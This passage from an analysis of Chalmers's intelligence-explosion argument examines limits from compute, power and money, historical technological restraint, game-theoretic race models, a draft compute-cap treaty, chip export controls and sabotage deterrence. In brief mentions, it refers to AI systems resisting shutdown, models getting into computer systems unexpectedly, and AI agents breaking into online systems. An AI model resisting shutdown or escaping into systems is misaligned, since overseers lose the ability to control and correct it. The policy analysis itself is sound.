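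In the strongest case for an explosion, AI improves hardware and the rest of the economy as well as software. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Research in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. The economist Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues. The two are compatible because the simulation concerns what would happen after AI had taken over all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's present contribution is enough.

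### Chips, power and money

Assuming a fixed stock of chips helps separate the effects of software and hardware, but the actual stock is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth accounts for much of AI's recent progress. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute produced the rest. If that is right, stopping chip production would slow progress by about half, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

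Power and chips can each hold back new data centres. TSMC's chief executive blames a shortage of chips, but power may become the main limit as chip supply grows, because power stations and transmission lines also take years to build. Local opposition is another limit. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. These projects may have had enough land, power and money, so the opposition is closer to what Chalmers calls active prevention than to a shortage.

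Money is a more fundamental limit, because spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If AI developers spent $500 billion a year on compute and doubled that amount every year, after about eight years they would need all of world output, which is now a little over $100 trillion. Cheaper chips or faster economic growth would allow compute to grow for longer. AI might bring about both, and Davidson and colleagues' simulation depends on this kind of economic feedback. Without that feedback, growth in investment in compute has to slow, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP.

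The loop from AI to money and back to compute already operates within individual companies. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and better models help them raise money for more chips. But outside investors fund most of their spending. If investors lost confidence, this funding could quickly disappear, long before the economy reached any physical limit, and it could return just as quickly.

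Chalmers's comparison of money with energy is therefore weaker than he suggests. Unlike the amount of energy available, the amount of money depends on what people believe about AI.

### Whether a compute limit is a defeater

A compute limit depends on how many chips exist and how well thinking can replace experiments. The number of chips is a circumstance that people can change by building more. How well thinking can replace experiments depends on how AI research works and how good the researchers are. If it can barely replace them (an elasticity of substitution close to zero), a system that is 10% more intelligent but has the same chips will not be 10% better at designing its successor. The proportionality thesis is then false for a fixed stock of chips, but it could still hold if the stock grows along with intelligence.

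Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so his argument does not need a software-only explosion. At the present rate of growth, the stock of AI chips grows a hundredfold in less than four years. Even at 20% a year, this would take about 25 years. If AI research had to wait for chips at every stage, superintelligence might arrive later than the few months after full automation that some people expect, but still within the decades Chalmers allows.

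Building more computing capacity helps less if Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate is correct. In that case, companies that increase both their research compute and the size of their training runs tenfold can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. They could expand research compute without training larger models, but competition discourages this. Better algorithms do not help either, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a full training run by the same proportion. This is more like a structural obstacle than a shortage, although larger training runs would still produce more capable models for as long as people could pay for them.

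By the standard of favourable circumstances suggested earlier, a slump in investment or a missing power line is a defeater, and legal limits on compute are a form of active prevention. But if AI++ needed more compute than people could build within decades, even if they wanted to, the amplification premise would be false.

Laboratories should be able to find out which of these is the case before anyone knows whether there will be an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing the results, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change for most managers to tell the cases apart. In the example with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research input by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if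 it is 2. A tenfold increase in researchers would raise it 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.3-fold in the second. An experiment on that scale would be too expensive with human researchers, but a laboratory could run it once AI systems were good enough to replace them.

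## Technologies people chose not to build

Chalmers uses "disinclination" for the case where people have the chips and money to build something more intelligent than they already have, but don't want to. Unlike a ban, disinclination needs no enforcement. Chalmers thinks most people may come to feel this way, but that may not be enough to prevent AI+. If 99% of people refuse to build it and the other 1% succeed, disinclination is not a defeater.

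People did not develop some valuable technologies that they probably could have. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled which technologies humanity will develop and in roughly what order. The Cosmos Institute quotes that claim, a form of the view that refusal never works for long, in order to dispute it.

### Human cloning

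In 1996 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They moved the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg whose nucleus they had removed. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 such eggs. In 2013 a team in Oregon used a similar method to make human embryos, from which it took stem cells. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported two healthy monkeys cloned from fetal cells, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Two other monkeys, which the team cloned from adult cells, died soon after birth.

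Cloning a person has therefore probably been feasible for some years, but with a high risk of miscarriage, deformity and early death. Nobody can say exactly when this became true, because finding out would have required trying to clone a person.

Some people did want to clone humans. In 2001 two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, announced plans to clone babies for infertile couples. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed that the first cloned baby had been born. No one has ever produced convincing evidence of a human clone.

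Some people did want to clone a human being, but most of them did not know how. The danger to the child, public revulsion and the likely end of their careers deterred the specialists who might have managed it. Dozens of countries also made reproductive cloning a crime, so it is hard to tell how much the specialists' reluctance mattered by itself. The United States comes closest to a test because Congress has never passed a general ban, though some states have and the federal drug regulator claims authority over the procedure. No American laboratory is known to have made a serious attempt.

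These specialists probably gave up a modest reward. If, for illustration, 10,000 customers a year paid $100,000 each, cloning would bring in $1 billion a year. It would have no obvious military use.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted nearly thirty years, which is short compared with Chalmers's window of centuries. Suppose there were a 2% chance each year that someone would clone a person. The chance of no clone in 29 years would be about 56%, so the record so far would be unsurprising, but the chance of none in 300 years would be about 0.2%. The history of cloning is therefore consistent with both a norm that will last for centuries and one that will break within a lifetime.

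### What restraint has cost

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and lists valuable ones that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. They include nuclear energy, geoengineering, much medical research, human cloning, and human genetic modification. She finds it striking that countries with quite different cultures have barely pursued the last two, without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks they would make a country more competitive.

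AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, has tried to measure some of these temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for three of them:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.
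- Nuclear power would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, in countries that turned away from it.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster, would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic.

These figures are rough, since each range spans a factor of ten, but they help answer the usual objection to comparing AI with cloning, which is that AI is far more valuable. If AI raised world output by a tenth, the gain would be a little over $10 trillion a year, which is near the top of the range for geoengineering, so people have apparently turned down rewards of that size before.

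None of the three is a good match for AI. Most of the value of geoengineering lies in the future, so nobody has yet had to resist the full incentive to build it. The benefits would also be spread over the whole world. A country with 15% of the world economy might receive 15% of them, or $150 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. A company that cooled the planet would have trouble charging for it, whereas an AI developer can charge for its product from the day of release.

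Challenge trials have the same problem, because a drug company would have received only a small part of the trillions that a faster vaccine was worth. The trials also needed approval from ethics boards, whose members can expect blame if a volunteer dies but not if thousands of people die during a delay. The approval requirement is closer to active prevention than to disinclination, because it could stop researchers who wanted to run such a trial.

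Some countries gave up nuclear power even though doing so threatened to cost identifiable companies money. AI Impacts attributes this to political decisions, accidents that served as warnings, and local opposition that grew into national movements. But other countries kept building reactors, and France kept its plants while Germany closed its own. If nuclear power were a technology that only had to be built once, Germany's decision would have made no difference.

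The way the researchers chose their cases is also a problem. Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that they were looking for actors who had strong incentives and yet hesitated or declined. Such cases show that restraint is possible, but they cannot show how common it is because they leave out the temptations people gave in to.

Grace also points to technologies that nobody opposed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. That seems right, and it counts against the view that a profitable AI system must appear as soon as it is possible. But people did eventually develop penicillin, and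 a delay of eleven years would hardly affect Chalmers's argument.

### A researcher who broke ranks

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most specialists had agreed that it was far too early to try this in people, but he did it anyway, and he needed only a small team, standard equipment and a few willing couples.

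The reward was small for everyone except He Jiankui, who hoped to be famous. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. For most inherited diseases, couples can have their embryos screened instead of edited. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case but has not investigated it or estimated its value. If editing could one day make people healthier or more intelligent, the total reward might be very large, but investors would have to wait twenty years for the children to grow up.

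Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third gene-edited child was born, but clinics did not rush to repeat the experiment. One could say that the norm against creating gene-edited children failed, since such children exist, or that it recovered.

A single violation of a norm against building AI++ might be irreversible. The world could punish He Jiankui and carry on much as before, because the three children born from his edited embryos cannot edit other embryos. But if one laboratory built an AI+ system disposed to create successors, that system could build AI++ itself. Chalmers thinks other AI+ systems might still be able to restrain it if they were built first. If it was built first, shaming the people responsible afterwards would be too late to prevent AI++.

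### One willing builder

A technology stays unbuilt only if every group able to build it chooses not to. If 100 groups could build AI+ and each independently had a 1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 63%. With ten groups, it would be about 10%. The number of capable groups therefore matters about as much as each group's reluctance.

Assuming that groups decide independently underestimates the chance that all of them will hold back. Researchers read the same papers, fear the same disasters and care what their colleagues think, so if nine groups hold back for good reasons, the tenth probably will too. Grace similarly points out that almost everyone avoids eating sand, without any enforced rule, because it is not in their interest. She argues that if AI++ were obviously fatal to whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop people.

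Few people are that certain, so Grace also considers a game between two players who may or may not build. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is some chance, p, of a catastrophe that costs both players ten units. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. Grace works out the case where p is 50%, but one can do it for any value:

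- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p.
- If both build, each can expect −1 − 10p.
- A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10, either to the catastrophe or to the rival.

When p is below 45%, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does better by doing the same as the other, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other. Above 90%, each does better by not building, whatever the other does.

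Grace stresses that these payoffs are invented, and the first threshold depends heavily on them. If the catastrophe is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, which is still low for human extinction, building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. With the larger loss, a researcher who put it at 10% would hold back if everyone else did, but one who put it at 5% would build. The decision would fall to the most optimistic group able to build, which is more likely than the others to have underestimated the danger.

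*The Future of Humanity* (Nick Bostrom, 2009) proposes a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". On this view, funders' short-term choices affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

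Bostrom's condition limits his conjecture much as "absent defeaters" limits Chalmers's argument, but it excludes far fewer cases. Both exclude a nuclear war that permanently ended research. If researchers everywhere lost interest in AI but continued with physics and medicine, Chalmers would count this as a defeater, whereas Bostrom's conjecture implies that disinclination towards one particular capability only delays its development.

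Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not a tautology. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people could develop a necessary technology but never did, even though research in general continued. Someone who trusts in restraint expects the second outcome for AI++. Bostrom offers a plausible mechanism for his view but no evidence that rules this outcome out, and he allows that the conjecture may have exceptions.

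Human cloning is not a clear exception to Bostrom's conjecture. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it, and people arguably have the capability to clone a human being, or very nearly, but leave it unused. People might likewise acquire the capability to build AI++ and never use it, so Chalmers's conclusion would still depend on there being no motivational defeater. The conjecture also has no deadline, so a capability that arrived in the year 5000 would satisfy it but not Chalmers's claim.

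### Whether frontier AI is too big for a minority

He Jiankui could work with a handful of people. Building the most capable AI systems takes billions of dollars, large data centres and many specialists, so only a few companies can attempt it. This gives reluctant people more influence than they had over gene editing, because a project on that scale depends on investors, suppliers, customers and neighbours as well as researchers.

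The argument has merit, but the refusal of a majority may not be enough to prevent AI+. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 specialists and there are 100,000 in the world. If 90% of them refuse to work on AI+, there are still enough for ten laboratories. The number falls to one only when 99% refuse. Funding works similarly, since a developer needs some willing investors even if the average investor is unwilling. Less widespread reluctance would still slow the work by raising wages and borrowing costs.

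The willing minority is also concentrated among people who work on the technology. In a survey of American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group it lists. This subgroup was presumably small, and even more of its members supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Still, the pattern is the opposite of the one for cloning, where experts were more reluctant than others.

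High costs may not last either. The economic research discussed earlier assumes that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples every year. If that continued, a system that costs $10 billion to train now would cost under $5 million in seven years, even without cheaper chips. This is Bostrom's mechanism, in which general progress brings a neglected project within reach of a small group. A majority that refused all AI work would slow that progress too, but if it refused only the last step and kept improving algorithms for other purposes, it would make the last step cheaper for someone else. A laboratory willing to take that step will also need to find fewer willing people as AI systems take over more of the research.

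Widespread reluctance could plausibly delay AI+ by years or even decades, but it seems much less likely to last for centuries without law or force to back it.

### What people say

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates among the first signatories. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

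The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is nearer to Chalmers's AI+ than to AI++. The prohibition it calls for is conditional. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. If developers met both conditions, the signatories would no longer object, so even a fully successful prohibition might only delay superintelligence. By asking for a prohibition, the signatories imply that they do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. They have some reason to doubt it. *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, published by Stephen's Lighthouse, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign, though one OpenAI employee did.

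Along with the statement, the institute released an online poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted by Bryson Gillette between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would be far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and able to design still better AI systems, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This is close to a description of an intelligence explosion. 64% thought that such AI should never be developed, or only once it had been shown to be safe and controllable, including 30% who chose "never". Another 16% were content for companies to develop it normally or as fast as possible.

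The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised the results by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development from 100%, which counts undecided respondents as opponents. The more useful figure here is the 30% who object to superintelligence as such, since the rest of the 64% object only to building it before it is safe.

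Support for a pause depends on how pollsters ask. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. The question described a proposal by "some experts" for a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and included no argument against it. About 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure.

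In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The bill defines superintelligent systems partly by their ability to resist being shut down.

Support was lower in the same month when respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Public First polled over 2,000 people in each of six countries for *Politico*: Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% thought AI was already advanced enough and work on more powerful systems should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted the work to continue because they expected great benefits. Donald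 Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, 44% to 40%, and nearly half said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Milder positions are more popular. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for independent safety standards. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, a fair summary of the American polls as a whole. None of them shows anything like the near-universal refusal that is necessary according to the one-willing-builder argument.

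### What people pay for

Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and many of the same people are customers of AI companies. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least once a week. Their subscriptions and attention help companies raise money for the next generation of systems, even if they dislike where those systems are heading. Two-thirds of respondents expected superhuman AI to be developed, while 23% expected either technological limits or the government to prevent it. People who consider superhuman AI undesirable but inevitable have little reason to stop using today's AI tools.

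Companies and governments are also spending as if they expected AI development to continue, and the stock of AI chips is growing fast. The Los Angeles Times reports that even the leaders of frontier AI companies now call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that President Trump resists one because he fears China would gain an advantage. Each side may sincerely prefer that everyone slow down. In Grace's game, players with that preference still build if they expect the others to build.

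This gap affects how much an opinion poll can explain. If AI++ had not arrived by 2300, the polls of 2025 and 2026 would give a defender of Chalmers's argument poor independent evidence of disinclination, because the public disapproved while the companies were building as fast as they could. Refusals by the people who could do the work or pay for it would be better evidence.

Residents' objections have already led developers to cancel data-centre projects, and data centres have become an issue in the midterm elections. Opposition to nuclear power also started locally before it became a national movement in several countries. Most objectors are probably thinking of their electricity bills or the noise, not superintelligence, but the developer still loses the site. It can then look for another town or country that wants the investment.

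## Bans, treaties and sabotage

Reluctance alone probably won't stop the most willing laboratory, so people who want to prevent superintelligence often ask governments to compel laboratories to stop. Chalmers mentions legal, financial and military means but doesn't describe them. Researchers and governments have since worked out versions of all three.

Chalmers classes prevention as a motivational defeater. This fits a treaty that nearly every government has signed, because one can then say that humanity has decided against AI+. It fits sabotage poorly, because if one state wrecks another's data centres, humanity has not made that decision, and the attack is an unfavourable circumstance for the people working there. This affects his judgment that the most likely defeaters are motivational, since someone who expects states to obstruct each other rather than agree could share his forecast but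 call the most likely defeaters situational.

### The race argument

In a footnote, Chalmers recalls discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the American military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. On this reasoning, Chinese AI+ would be far more dangerous for the United States than American AI+. Chalmers adds that one might expect an arms race once people grasp the possible consequences.

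Grace's game, in which each of two players either builds or holds back, shows when this reasoning works. Let the players be the United States and China. Building costs one unit, a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, and a catastrophe costs each side 100. If there is a 5% chance of catastrophe whenever anyone builds, the expected results are as follows, with the American result first:

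| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 3.5 |
| **United States builds** | 3.5, −14.5 | −6, −6 |

Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and lose six units each, although neither would lose anything if both held back. The West Point group was right about a game like this one. If the United States alone held back, its result would fall from −6 to −14.5, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 5%.

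The answer changes if both sides think the danger is greater. At 10%, a side that builds alone expects to lose two units, so neither wants to be the only builder, and mutual restraint is stable. But restraint requires trust, because a side that holds back while the other builds expects to lose 19 units, against 11 if it builds too. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other is building is below 20%. If losing the race meant a loss of 30 units instead of ten, which is closer to how the West Point group saw Chinese AI+, that threshold would be about 7%.

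The table also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, but competitors in a hurry may skip safety tests. If a race raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 15%, each side would do better to hold back even while the other was building.

Enforcement can make restraint stable even if people's views of how dangerous AI is don't change. In the 5% case, suppose inspectors find some secret projects in time to stop them, and a builder they stop loses the one unit it put in. To deter cheating, inspectors must stop at least 78% of projects. If other countries also impose sanctions worth ten units, stopping a quarter is enough.

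These payoffs are invented, like Grace's, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the West Point argument is about one country stopping by itself, and it does not rule out two countries stopping each other.

### A draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development when few people had drafted a concrete text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such AI would be at least AI+ in Chalmers's terms, but not necessarily AI++.

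The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train another on that scale.

To check compliance, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold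 in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. The chip limit would therefore do more to prevent training runs that are banned outright than runs that only lack approval.

Scher and colleagues want every country to join the halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out. If these failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" those countries' work. A legal halt would therefore depend on financial pressure and, as a last resort, perhaps on military force.

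The draft lets existing chips remain in use, which makes it less costly but also easier to abandon. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres and might need little time to build something dangerous. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, starting again might take a decade or more. The outcome of the game depends on whether the inspectors find a project early enough to stop it, and they have less time when a country has a large stock of chips.

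The draft also has to take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Its present limits apply to training, so they would not stop people from running a system that could already automate AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that the coalition would then have to control the use of AI as well, which would be much more invasive. In November 2025 they thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will for that.

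### Why a compute ceiling erodes

A limit on operations restricts capability only while the number of operations needed for a given capability stays the same. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that better algorithms cut this number to a third every year. At that rate, a capability would need 1/243 as many operations after five years. A system that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, less than half the lower threshold, so its makers would not need approval. The 16 chips that anyone may own could train it in about six days.

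Lowering the limits at the same rate would not work for long. To allow no more capability than before, the coalition would have to cut the chip allowance threefold every year, and the allowance would fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

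The estimates already discussed range from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the compute needed falls 100,000-fold in five years, and the gap between the two thresholds closes in two years instead of about four. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than any current method, and the coalition might have no warning of it.

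Scher and colleagues propose also banning research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

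The ban on algorithmic research is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because new ideas can't be detected by their electricity use. But an imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed algorithmic progress to 20% a year, the hundredfold gap between the thresholds would take about 25 years to close.

The ceiling would also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and the agreement would limit the chips they could use. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, which the agreement would forbid. Estimates from years of rapidly growing compute may therefore exaggerate how fast a ceiling would erode. Even so, a threefold annual gain would have to shrink a great deal before a fixed ceiling could last for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

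### Chip export controls

The financial means Chalmers mentions could include withholding money, but governments have done more to withhold chips. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. These companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

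National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. It can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre starts serving a restricted customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

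The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates. American policy has otherwise loosened. The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which officials never enforced, and removes a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

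These controls are much weaker than those in the MIRI draft. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the draft agreement's prohibition starts, in about a month. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for such a run without exceeding the American limit.

The controls also have a different purpose, which is to slow China down rather than AI in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the United States leads in this technology and wants the world to adopt American products. The policy applies the West Point reasoning, since a government that fears a rival's AI+ obstructs the rival and continues its own work.

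Even the American attempt to slow China through chip export controls has limits. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist, and that his administration is divided over how hard to press Beijing. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. On Chalmers's definition, the controls would be a defeater only if they prevented AI+ or AI++ altogether, which they cannot do while American companies keep building AI. But if the two countries reached an agreement, the export licensing system could help enforce it.

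### Sabotage as a deterrent

States that do not trust each other enough for a treaty might still threaten each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, which could involve anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Every state expects this response, so none makes the attempt.

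Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks. They contrast this situation with proposals for one state to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, or for someone to use advanced AI to destroy everyone else's chips. They argue that the threat of attack, if states maintain it carefully, could both discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

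The stability of deterrence by sabotage is disputed. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and treats both its likelihood and ways of making it more stable as subjects for further research. One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that AI development has no single, unmistakable act like the missile launch that mutual assured destruction deters. A training run for a commercial chatbot may look the same from outside as one for a bid for dominance, and an improvement in algorithms might not be visible at all.

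A rival that cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one may attack a harmless one, which may start a war. If it waits for proof, copies of the system may already exist outside the target. In the game, the threat of sabotage replaces inspections, but that threat also gives states reason to bury their data centres or spread them out. This makes the data centres harder to inspect and sabotage, and leaves the attacker with more violent options.

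Sabotage mostly delays a project. The victim can repair a corrupted training run or rebuild a data centre, so the attacker must be able to keep striking for as long as the victim wants to continue. Even a perfectly stable regime might not prevent AI++. It would deter a sudden bid for dominance, but several states could still approach AI++ together, in steps that none of them thought worth attacking.

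Covert sabotage is the hardest kind of prevention to identify. A cyberattack may work best if the victim's engineers mistake the damage for their own errors, and outsiders would then wrongly treat the failure as evidence against one of Chalmers's premises.

### Where governments stand

In American documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not superintelligence. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An official who promises to promote super intelligence may therefore mean chatbots rather than AI++.

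On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

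The accord gained some deadlines when officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of these commitments limits how capable a model may be or how much compute a company may use to train it.

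At a summit in September, US President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

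Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat wider aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in control.

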